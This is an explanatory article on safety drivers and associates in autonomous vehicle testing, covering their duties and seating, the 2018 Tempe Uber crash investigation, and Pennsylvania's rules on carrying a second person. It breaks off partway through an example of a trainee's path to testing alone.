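# Safety associates on board autonomous vehicles: what they do, how many ride, where they sit, and whether they prevent crashes

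## What the person on board is there to do

A safety associate is an employee who rides in an automated vehicle to watch it drive and step in when it fails. Companies that test or run robotaxis, shuttles and self-driving trucks use many names for the job, including safety operator, test driver, steward and safety officer. The term "safety associate" comes from Pennsylvania's 2018 testing guidance, which uses "secondary safety associate" for a second person, qualified as a safety driver, who supports the first.

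The job titles don't make clear who can drive the vehicle and who can only stop it. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, with a steering wheel and pedals within reach. A safety monitor sits in any other seat and can at most stop the vehicle or call for help. An attendant rides on a shuttle or bus and also looks after the passengers. A vehicle with no such employee inside is in driverless operation. The *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) from Motional, a Hyundai-backed robotaxi company, reports that the public could already hail fully driverless cars in ten US cities.

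### Why a vehicle built to drive itself carries a person

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for the vehicle industry, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Systems at Levels 1 and 2 help with steering or speed but "rely on a human driver to monitor the environment" (SAE International, *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5*, 2015). From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system (the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged) also monitors the environment.

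The upper levels differ in who responds when the system cannot continue driving. At Level 3, a person in the vehicle must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, nobody has to, because the system itself brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. A Level 4 system drives only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours its developers designed it for, whereas a Level 5 system has no such limit.

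A Level 4 vehicle is intended to operate without a safety driver, but nobody has yet shown that a prototype works as intended. It may misread a pedestrian and continue without any warning, an error known as a silent failure. The software that should detect problems and bring the car to a safe stop is also being tested, so the developer cannot rely on it to signal when help is needed.

In the November 2023 text of its *Code of Practice* for automated vehicle trials, the UK government asked the safety driver to monitor both the road and the vehicle's systems, ready to resume control "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". It revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the update history of the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019). Britain now also has a separate route for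 vehicles without a safety driver. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) uses "trialling" only for operations with a person ready to take control, and "piloting" only for those without one.

Supervising a prototype differs from driving. Ordinary drivers know what the car will do next because they decide it, but a safety driver has to keep track of what the road requires and, separately, of what the machine seems about to do. The job also differs from that of a Level 3 customer, who may wait for a request to take over. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group affiliated with SAE, calls the Level 3 customer a "fallback-ready user" and the employee in a prototype a "fallback test driver". The consortium expects the test driver to anticipate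 failures and to control the vehicle when they happen.

The first of these becomes harder as the system improves, because failures become rarer and people pay less attention the longer they watch something that works. The consortium therefore wants recruits who like new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and who keep expecting the car to fail after it has succeeded many times.

### A shift from start to finish

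Work begins before the vehicle moves. In the procedure the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends, a support team confirms that new software has passed its tests, collects the logs of earlier trips, and checks that the crew members are rested and have not taken anything that would impair them. The crew then walks around the vehicle to check the tyre wear, windshield, lights and batteries, and to make sure the sensors are clean, unscratched and firmly mounted. At least once a day, a manager briefs the crew on the route, the weather, software changes since their last drive, and the system's known limitations. Any change of crew, vehicle or trip starts the procedure again.

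The list of limitations probably improves safety more than the walkaround does, because a safety driver who knows that the current software handles roadworks badly can have a foot over the brake before the first cone is visible.

On the road, the person on board watches both the traffic and a screen that shows the state of the system. One person cannot watch both at once, so the consortium recommends having at least two people on board during early-stage testing. The safety driver watches the road while a co-driver takes notes, monitors the system's status and talks to the control centre. Either may speak up about a hazard, but otherwise they should talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle. The consortium also rules out personal phones, food, smoking and headphones for the safety driver.

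The hard part of the job is deciding when to take over. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 60 metres ahead of a car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. Hard braking on a dry road needs roughly 29 metres. That leaves 31 metres, or about a second and a half, for the safety driver to notice the pedestrian, judge whether the car is going to react, and get a foot onto the pedal. An ordinary driver has the same amount of time but doesn't have to predict what the car will do. If the safety driver brakes at the first doubt, no one learns whether the system would have coped, but waiting to find out may leave too little room to stop. The consortium trains safety drivers to take control before a situation becomes unsafe, and makes safe operation their sole responsibility, ahead of whatever the engineers hoped to learn from the trip.

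Taking over should be simple. When an operator rides in a Motional car, the car has the normal steering wheel and pedals, a disengagement button on the wheel, and a red emergency stop button. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by either the person or the system, after which the person is an ordinary driver. The person can mistake which mode the car is in, either before or after the switch. Someone who believes the system is still steering when it is not may be worse off than someone who never engaged it, so training covers how to tell which mode is active. *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), from the British national standards body, BSI, requires trial organisers to show that their override is dependable enough to count as a safety measure.

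In 2023, the UK government recommended that the vehicle log every intervention and its time, and record speed, steering and braking at least ten times a second. For an incident, it suggested keeping data from 30 seconds before to 15 seconds after, at fifty readings a second. After the trip, the crew reviews the unplanned interventions with engineers. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium avoids the word "disengagement" in this work because people in the industry also use it for routine handovers, such as the end of a planned test or a rest break. A count of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of crashes averted.

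The person on board also has duties unrelated to driving, such as answering a nervous passenger, explaining the vehicle to a police officer, or calling an ambulance. When Motional has operators on board, they deal with police and emergency crews. For driverless cars, the company has to replace them with remote customer support, plans shared with local police in advance, and field staff it can send to the scene.

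These tasks serve different purposes, and a company can easily credit the whole job with a benefit that comes from one part of it. Vehicle checks, watching the road and timely takeovers prevent crashes. Calling for help, securing the car and guiding a fire crew limit the harm after a crash. Notes and debriefings give developers information that may prevent crashes in later versions. A uniformed employee in the front seat may reassure riders and regulators, whether or not that employee could prevent a crash. The tasks can also interfere with each other. For example, a safety driver can't watch the road while typing a note about an odd lane change.

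### What each seat allows

SAE defines an in-vehicle fallback test driver as a person who can respond to hazards using the vehicle's own brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector, a definition the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium reproduces. In an ordinary car, only the driver's seat has all of these controls.

| Place | What the person can see | What the person can control |
|---|---|---|
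| Driver's seat | The full road ahead, and the mirrors | Steering, brake, accelerator, gears, emergency stop |
| Front passenger seat | Almost the same road ahead, but mirrors angled for someone else | Typically a stop command, without steering |
| Rear seat | A forward view past seats and heads | At most a stop button or a call for help |
| Standing in a shuttle | Road or passengers, depending on which way the person faces | An emergency stop, and on some vehicles a manual controller |
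| Outside the vehicle | The vehicle itself from nearby, or camera images from afar | Anything from full remote driving to advice alone |

The loss of steering matters more than the slightly worse view. A stop command helps when the danger is ahead and there is room to brake, but it doesn't help if a lorry drifts in from the side. Stopping suddenly in a fast lane can also cause a crash. The UK government accepted an emergency stop as the minimum control only away from public roads and only for vehicles limited to 15 mph (less than seven metres per second). On public roads, it wanted someone who could take over the driving.

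The 2023 code allowed a safety driver to be outside the vehicle, provided that they had the means to resume control and the organisers dealt with delays and dropouts in the data link. The standards bodies are more cautious. BSI's PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling. Guide*, covers people outside only while they have the vehicle in sight. BSI's 2026 specification for trial safety applies only where the person is on board and able to intervene at once. SAE International's J3018, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), does not cover remote driving.

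"Remote operator" is a loose term for a person outside the vehicle who advises, supervises or drives it over a data link. Motional's remote agents can suggest a way out of a confusing situation or order the car to make a safe stop, but they never drive it, and Motional does not treat them as a failsafe.

In February 2021, Motional announced that it was running "driverless vehicles" on public roads in Las Vegas (Motional, 2021). The driver's seat was empty, but a "safety steward" in the front passenger seat monitored the route and could stop the car. No steward had needed to do so, but that is weak evidence of how much protection they offered, because Motional was keeping to residential areas in daylight, according to The Robot Report. Cruise, then a rival in San Francisco, also had an employee in the passenger seat.

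Motional later ran public rides with operators, paused, rebuilt its software and went through the sequence again. In *Our Journey to Commercialize Driverless Ride Hail in Las Vegas*, Major (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that readers might see a Motional car in the city with nobody in the driver's seat, but did not mention the seat beside it. *Motional Goes Driver-Out, Waymo Meets Elephant*, a Ride AI newsletter item also from February, included the company's clarification that the safety driver had moved to the front passenger seat.

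When the public could again book Motional's cars through Uber, in March 2026, Uber described a vehicle operator "monitoring the road ahead from behind the steering wheel". Within about six weeks, Motional had people in the passenger seat for tests and in the driver's seat for paying customers. Operators stayed in the public service until 2 December 2026, when Motional launched fully driverless commercial rides, according to The Korea Herald's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (2026).

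An employee in the passenger seat can't steer or accelerate, but the developer gets a more accurate test because the employee can't quietly correct a weak system's driving. The employee also no longer does the job that the American guidance describes. SAE's definition, read literally, does not fit a steward who can only stop the car, and J3018 covers only testing that an in-vehicle fallback test driver oversees.

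### Selection, training, hours and attention

SAE International (2020) rewrote J3018 largely to incorporate the consortium's practice from the year before, and raised J3018 from an information report to a recommended practice. The agreement between these two American documents is therefore not evidence that two groups reached the same view independently.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium asks that candidates have three years of licensed driving and no serious moving violation in the past three years, and that they undergo a driving test, a drug test and a criminal record check. Candidates also complete interviews and questionnaires about their attitude to safety.

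Training then goes in stages, with an examination before anyone proceeds to public roads:

- Trainees start with classroom work and manual driving on a closed course, including evasive manoeuvres.
- They learn what each type of sensor does well and badly, so that their trust in the system can rise and fall with conditions.
- Still on the closed course, instructors stage scenes with actors and then introduce faults that the system cannot handle, so that the trainee has to step in. The consortium forbids such deliberate faults on public roads.
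- The last stage is supervised driving in traffic, which may begin with the trainee as co-driver.

Refresher courses repeat the fault exercises because a safety driver on a mature system may go months without a real emergency. SAE International also says that novices should ride with experienced testers, and that nobody should retune the driving software during a test until a qualified person has judged the risk acceptable.

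PAS 1884 covers many of the same topics as the American documents, along with a few that they treat lightly or not at all. It lists passenger welfare, freight management, the points at which control changes hands, and the criteria for abandoning a trial. It also covers future vehicles with what BSI calls "non-conventional controls", for which training in an ordinary car may not prepare a safety driver well. The guide omits the test engineer who may sit beside the driver, so it offers little help on how the two should divide the work.

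The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium suggests a 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving, and more in complex surroundings. It sets no maximum shift but advises companies to put one in writing, adapted from federal limits in other transport jobs. Those limits are eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten or eleven hours of driving for bus and truck drivers, and twelve hours for railway staff. The consortium acknowledges that there is no definitive research on shift limits for this work. A trucker's limit looks generous to me, because a safety driver, unlike a trucker, doesn't have the steering to stay busy with. The UK government gave no figure either, but told organisers to consider limits per day and per session, and a back-up driver to prevent exhaustion.

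The consortium also wants a camera or similar device to monitor the safety driver, ideally with an immediate alarm if the driver looks away from the road, drops their head or moves their hands too far from the wheel. Where a system has no alarm, the consortium says managers should review the recordings from time to time. An alarm can bring the driver's eyes back to the road within a second or so, while a review may not find the lapse until days later. The consortium expects monitoring to matter more as the technology matures, because drivers are more likely to lose attention when incidents are less frequent.

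All of this advice is voluntary, and BSI does not certify anyone under PAS 1884. In Britain, a court deciding liability may take into account that a company ignored the government's code. The American consortium issued its practice in November 2019, twenty months after a test car with a single safety driver on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

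## Tempe, 2018: a fatal crash with one operator on board

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was the first pedestrian known to have died after a self-driving car hit her. Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 struck her at 39 mph. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental automated driving system, which was driving at the time. The only person in the car was the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job title at Uber was "vehicle operator".

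The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, obtained the car's data and in-car video and interviewed Uber's staff. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash.

### The last six seconds

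| Seconds before impact | Speed | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 mph | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; label: vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her; label: unknown object, stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Label alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
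| 2.6 | 45 mph | Label: bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Label: unknown object, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Label: bicycle, in the car's path; one-second delay begins | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Delay ends; alert sounds; system plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
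| 0.02 | 39 mph | System disengages | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software kept changing its classification of her. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the type changed, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only by tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

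Uber's software treated a predicted collision as an emergency if avoiding it required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, or a change in braking sharper than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the safety driver took over first. Uber called this "action suppression" and said it was worried that false alarms would otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system braked up to its limits if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

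The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left. By a rough calculation, the impact speed without the delay would still have been about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later.

### Why everything depended on the safety driver

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched both off whenever the automated driving system was engaged, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

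Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its automatic braking alone avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

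That left Vasquez, the operator, to prevent the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the evidence file, describes the operator as "the primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. It expected them to step in if a collision was imminent, but not if the system had misjudged a harmless object. The system gave no alert when action suppression began, so operators had to tell the two situations apart on their own.

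Streetsblog SF (2018) quoted the agency's preliminary finding that "the system is not designed to alert the operator." The final investigation found that the system did give an alert, but only after the one-second delay, a fifth of a second before impact, which was too late to be of practical use.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded at first detection, the same response would have left her enough room to stop. But the system had registered no fault, and a driver would probably have learned to ignore an alarm that sounded for every object the car could not identify.

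### From two people to one

When Vasquez joined Uber in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road. The other sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and made notes on unusual events, a task Uber called "tagging". According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, this "co-pilot" also identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the operations centre. Those duties are hard to reconcile with an Uber spokesman's statement after the crash that the second person had been there for data work, not safety.

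Uber combined the two jobs in September and October 2017, and Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. Uber said it made the change because a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for the driver to do and because smaller crews let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two people per car.

The second reason looks weak for Tempe, where Uber had 254 operators for 40 cars. The operators worked in ten teams, three of which were on shift when the crash happened. If the teams were the same size, about 76 people were on duty, almost enough to put two in every car.

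After Uber removed the second operator, the driver had to watch the road, supervise the system and tag events on the tablet. Uber limited tagging in a moving car to one or two touches, but even that required looking away from the road. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had made the work less complex, but concluded that removing the second person had increased the demands on the driver and removed a layer of protection. In its view, a colleague could have spotted a hazard and acted to prevent a crash, and would also have reminded the driver of her responsibilities.

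### Where the driver looked, and who checked

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap along the same section of Mill Avenue. A car at 45 mph travels more than 500 metres in that time. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

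Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it since re-engaging the system 19 minutes earlier. Streaming-service records show that her account was playing a television programme from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. The human-factors specialist Green writes in *Death By Uber 4* that she said she was using Slack, a messaging app, to communicate with Uber's base. The streaming records cannot prove which screen she was looking at, but whether she was watching the programme or using Slack, she was not watching the road.

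Uber's managers had access to the video and could have found out earlier, but they checked it infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. They recorded a check only when they found a violation, so Uber could not tell investigators how often they had checked. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

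The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. By March 2018 she had completed the test loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

The working conditions made inattention more likely. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving in a shift and required a break only after four and a half hours. In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, three former Uber operators described exhaustion, boredom and a false sense of security. But fatigue does not seem to explain this crash. Investigators found no evidence that Vasquez was fatigued, and she had been driving for only about 45 minutes.

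### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to pay less attention to a reliable system. The agency attributed all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving group had no dedicated safety manager, no operational safety division and no formal safety plan.

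The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person on board. The state set up an oversight committee in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

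Two board members emphasized the company's role more. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by Uber, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. The vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber had become complacent too, because it removed the second person when testing seemed to be going well.

The agency made six recommendations:

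- The federal road-safety regulator should require companies that test automated vehicles to submit safety self-assessments.
- The same regulator should evaluate those assessments, including the plans for keeping operators attentive.
- Arizona should require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators.
- Arizona should have experts review each application before it grants a permit.
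- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should encourage other states to adopt both of those measures.
- Uber should finish introducing a formal safety management system.

None of the six set a minimum crew size, even though the agency had criticised the removal of the second person.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, now called "mission specialists". The person in the driver's seat was responsible only for watching the road and taking over. The person in the front passenger seat did the tagging and acted as a second monitor of the road and the system. Using two people on this loop exceeded Pennsylvania's guidance, which asked for a second person only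 on roads with speed limits above 25 mph.

Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

Uber also changed its cars. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. It ended action suppression and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, the newer software recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

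Uber made these changes together and also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, so no one can tell from its later safety record what effect the second person had.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez was later indicted for negligent homicide. According to Green's website, Visual Expert, she eventually agreed to plead guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation in July 2023.

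The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of outcome. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Much of the Tempe case fits her argument. Vasquez did not disable the Volvo's emergency braking, design the one-second delay or remove her co-pilot. Green argues that the investigators treated her as the probable cause largely because she had the last chance to prevent the crash. He writes that Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent it, and that one of its engineers had expressed concern only days earlier. He also calls it "nonsense" to expect anyone to concentrate on the same monotonous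 road for 73 laps.

Vasquez still controlled what mattered most, whether she looked at the road. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and three weeks of training, and Uber had gone through its phone rules with her. The programme began playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so boredom during that evening's drive cannot explain why she started it, though months of uneventful laps may have made watching feel safe.

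Green also doubts that every normal driver would have avoided Herzberg. The police visibility test was certainly generous, because the officer who saw a stand-in from 194 metres was travelling at 5 mph and presumably expecting to find her. The NTSB made a more careful estimate, starting when the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

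That estimate appears cautious because it seems to subtract braking time from the time available, although a car covers less ground while braking than at constant speed. A calculation based on distances gives about two and a half seconds to react. Some drivers might still have reacted too late to an unexpected pedestrian at night, but most who were watching the road would probably have stopped or slowed considerably.

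Elish's idea is therefore a better explanation of who was punished than of the driving. Vasquez was plainly inattentive, but Uber had made the car's safety depend on one person's attention and rarely checked it.

### Would a second person have prevented the death?

The NTSB found that removing the second person had increased the risk, but did not say that a second person would have saved Herzberg. Uber's earlier crash record doesn't settle the question either, because the published figures do not separate cars with one operator from cars with two. Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

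A colleague might have had to shout a warning, since the investigators did not describe a brake at the passenger seat. In the actual crash, Vasquez braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. If a colleague had recognised the danger and spoken one second after the car left the curve, and Vasquez had looked up half a second later and reacted at the same speed, she would have braked about 0.7 seconds before impact. That would have been too late to stop but early enough to slow the car to roughly 25 mph. A colleague typing on the laptop might not have seen Herzberg at all.

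The colleague's presence would probably have mattered more than any warning. Vasquez would have had to play a television programme for 40 minutes beside someone whom Uber encouraged to report such behaviour, which is a strong deterrent but not a perfect one. Uber's list of 18 phone violations begins in April 2017, when cars still had crews of two, so some of those operators may have used their phones with a colleague beside them. Two people can also become complacent together, and researchers have tested this possibility in experiments on pairs of people doing monitoring tasks.

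On this evidence, a second person would probably have prevented the death, mainly by keeping the driver off her phone. The camera system that Uber installed afterwards might also have prevented it, even with only one person on board. More than 23 minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds, which would have set off the system's chime and sent a report to her supervisor.

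## Pennsylvania's rule for a second person

When the Tempe crash happened, Pennsylvania had no rule about how many people a test car should carry. In 2016 the state's transportation department, PennDOT, had set up a task force of companies, universities and public officials to recommend a testing policy. The main recommendations, as PennDOT lists them, covered matters such as crash data, cybersecurity and temporary bans on testing on certain roads, but they did not include a requirement for a second person in the car. One would have required companies to notify PennDOT before using a vehicle with no operator.

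Three weeks after the crash, PennDOT's secretary, Leslie Richards, announced an interim policy. PennDOT asked companies for the names of their drivers, proof of a training programme and the routes they planned to use, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *PennDOT Implements Automated Vehicle Safety Oversight Plan*. The policy still did not set a crew size. PennDOT first mentioned a second person in July, in its *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* (2018), which took effect on 1 August.

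### What PennDOT asked for in 2018

The guidance had three provisions on crew size:

- On every road, a safety driver had to sit in the driver's seat, either driving or actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take over at once.
- On roads with a posted limit above 25 mph, a secondary safety associate had to be on board as well, in the front passenger seat if the vehicle had one.
- A company that wanted to use a single person on those faster roads had to show PennDOT a plan for "enhanced performance driver training".

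The threshold depended on the road's speed limit, not the car's speed, although press accounts at the time often described it as a rule about fast driving. A test car crawling through a traffic jam on a road with a 35 mph limit needed two people, while a car travelling at 25 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit needed only one.

PennDOT could request a second person in the vehicle but not require one. It read existing state law as already requiring a licensed driver in the driver's seat and prohibiting unmanned or remote testing. Koopman (2018), in *Amid AV safety concerns, regulators focus on humans behind the wheel*, explained that the new rules went beyond the state's motor vehicle law and so remained voluntary until legislators endorsed them. Richards nevertheless expected every company testing in the state to comply.

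Companies applied with a "Notice of Testing", and PennDOT had ten business days to approve it, decline it or ask for clarification. Approval lasted a year. PennDOT could suspend it after a serious injury, or if the vehicle used the same driving software as one the NTSB was investigating. The interim policy had required companies to stop testing any such vehicle immediately. The July text left suspension to PennDOT's discretion, so Uber could return to automated testing in Pittsburgh that December while the Tempe investigation was still open.

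### The second person's job

PennDOT defined the associate's role as giving the safety driver "support, guidance, relief or other support services" and left the details to each company's safety plan. "Relief" suggests that the two could swap seats, which would explain why both needed the same qualification.

Both people had to complete the company's own safety driver training. PennDOT listed what a safety plan should describe, including:

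- ordinary driving skills, such as visual search, hazard perception, night driving and responding to sudden emergencies;
- the limits of the automated driving system, and how a driver decides to switch it off;
- ways to avoid distraction and fatigue, and awareness of drug and alcohol impairment;
- inspections and procedures before and after each trip;
- tasks that divide a person's visual and mental attention while operating an automated vehicle.

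The last of these is closest to what went wrong in Tempe. But PennDOT set no minimum hours and required no examination, and a company could skip the whole description by submitting a safety self-assessment based on the federal regulator's 2017 guidance. The definition of a secondary safety associate relies on the safety plan to specify the person's duties, so a company that submitted the self-assessment instead might have had no document on file with the state describing those duties.

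PennDOT also wanted the on/off control for the automated driving system to be within easy reach of both people, as well as police and emergency crews. This gave the associate limited power over the car, because if the person behind the wheel is looking at a phone when the associate switches the system off, nobody is driving. An associate who sees a pedestrian ahead and a distracted driver alongside would do better to shout first. PennDOT did not ask for a second brake pedal like a driving instructor's.

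Only the safety driver had a duty to monitor the vehicle. The definition did not require the associate to watch the road, so an engineer who spent the whole trip typing notes could satisfy it. That fits the view Koopman took in a blog post, *July 2018 PennDOT AV Testing Guidance* (2018), where he approved of having two people because they could "tend to both the safety driving and the testing". On this view, the associate prevents crashes mainly by taking work away from the driver. If the associate is meant to be a second lookout, the definition is too loose, and the value of having one depends on whether two people notice more than one, which researchers have tested.

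### Why 25 mph?

PennDOT gave no reason in the guidance for choosing 25 mph and cited no study or crash data. Koopman suggested two justifications in his blog post: pedestrians are less likely to die when a slow car hits them, and a safety driver can have more time to react at low speed.

The second reason is easy to check with the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps into the road 60 metres ahead. With the same hard braking, the safety driver has the following time to notice, decide and reach the pedal:

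| Speed | Distance needed to brake | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 9 metres | 4.6 seconds |
| 35 mph | 17 metres | 2.7 seconds |
| 45 mph | 29 metres | 1.5 seconds |

Lowering the speed has a large benefit. A car at 45 mph also has more than three times the kinetic energy of the same car at 25 mph. But the benefit and the energy both change gradually with speed, so neither is a reason to set the threshold at 25 mph instead of 20 or 30. PennDOT may have wanted a number already on road signs, since 25 mph is the usual limit on local residential streets in Pennsylvania.

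Those streets also have hazards that appear much closer to the car. If a child runs out from between parked cars 15 metres ahead, a safety driver at 25 mph has about half a second to react, less than the driver at 45 mph had in the example above. Any extra time at low speed helps only if the safety driver is watching, and Koopman was unsure whether one person could stay alert enough even then. A quiet street may be duller to supervise than a busy main road, so the rule could leave a safety driver alone where attention is most likely to drift.

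Transport Topics' *Pennsylvania Increases Safety Measures for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* collected reactions to the guidelines in the first days, but none of the quoted statements offered evidence about crew size or speed. Most companies said they needed to study the guidelines before discussing specifics. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks and was then also testing cars, praised a "balanced framework". Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, thanked PennDOT. Uber expected to comply and had already adopted several of the measures. Carnegie Mellon University, which had tested automated vehicles in Pittsburgh since the 1980s, also said it would comply.

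PennDOT later said it had revised its guidance over several months, with several rounds of review and roughly 40 hours of discussion with testers. It attributed the changes to advances in the industry and best practices. The rule therefore seems to have been negotiated, which is a reasonable way to write voluntary guidance but doesn't show that the threshold was right.

Nobody could use the reports PennDOT later collected to compare the crash rates of cars with one person and cars with two. Twice a year, companies reported their automated mileage as broad ranges, the main type of road they used, the counties they tested in, and the jobs and buildings they had added. They had to report serious crashes within six hours, but PennDOT did not ask how many people had been in the car. It also did not collect the number of takeovers or any measure of how attentive the drivers were.

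Koopman wanted companies to report this sort of thing, such as how often drivers lost attention and what the company did about it. He objected more strongly to the exception for enhanced training and the lack of independent auditing. PennDOT hadn't defined the training, and he doubted that any amount of it would keep a person engaged through long periods of supervising a machine. He feared a "loophole" that would put solo drivers in an impossible position. Koopman had his own ties to the matter, having advised PennDOT and co-founded a company that sells safety services to the industry, but on this point he was arguing against the text he had helped with.

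### Two people by default

PennDOT issued a new edition in September 2020 as Publication 950. It removed the speed threshold and made two people the default on every road. It also allowed the second person to sit somewhere other than the front passenger seat, provided that communication with the driver did not suffer. A company that wanted someone to test alone now needed a reviewed and audited plan, and the person had to meet specific conditions:

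- 200 hours of experience, 100 of them on public roads;
- 30 hours at night and 30 in bad weather, where the company's testing made these relevant;
- a clean driving record for three years;
- a satisfactory result on a measure of attentiveness.

Only hours with a second person present counted towards the total.

The new edition addressed much of Koopman's criticism, though that criticism may not have been the cause. It defined "enhanced" training, provided for an audit of the plan, and no longer accepted slow streets as a reason to have only one person on board. This last change also made the rule simpler to follow, because a crew no longer had to plan its route around speed limits or pick up a colleague before turning onto a main road.

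Judging by the relaxed seating rule, PennDOT seems to have valued conversation between the two people more than the second person's view of the road or access to the controls. An engineer can take notes and talk to the driver just as well from the back seat, but a lookout is better placed in front.

### One trainee's path to testing alone

Suppose a company in Pittsburgh tests by day and night and in all weather. A new trainee with a clean record spends 20 hours a week in its test car, always with a colleague. She spends the first five weeks on a closed course, which gives her 100 hours, and the next five on public roads, which brings her total to 200. Her manager schedules six of her weekly hours after dark, so she also completes the 30 hours at night.

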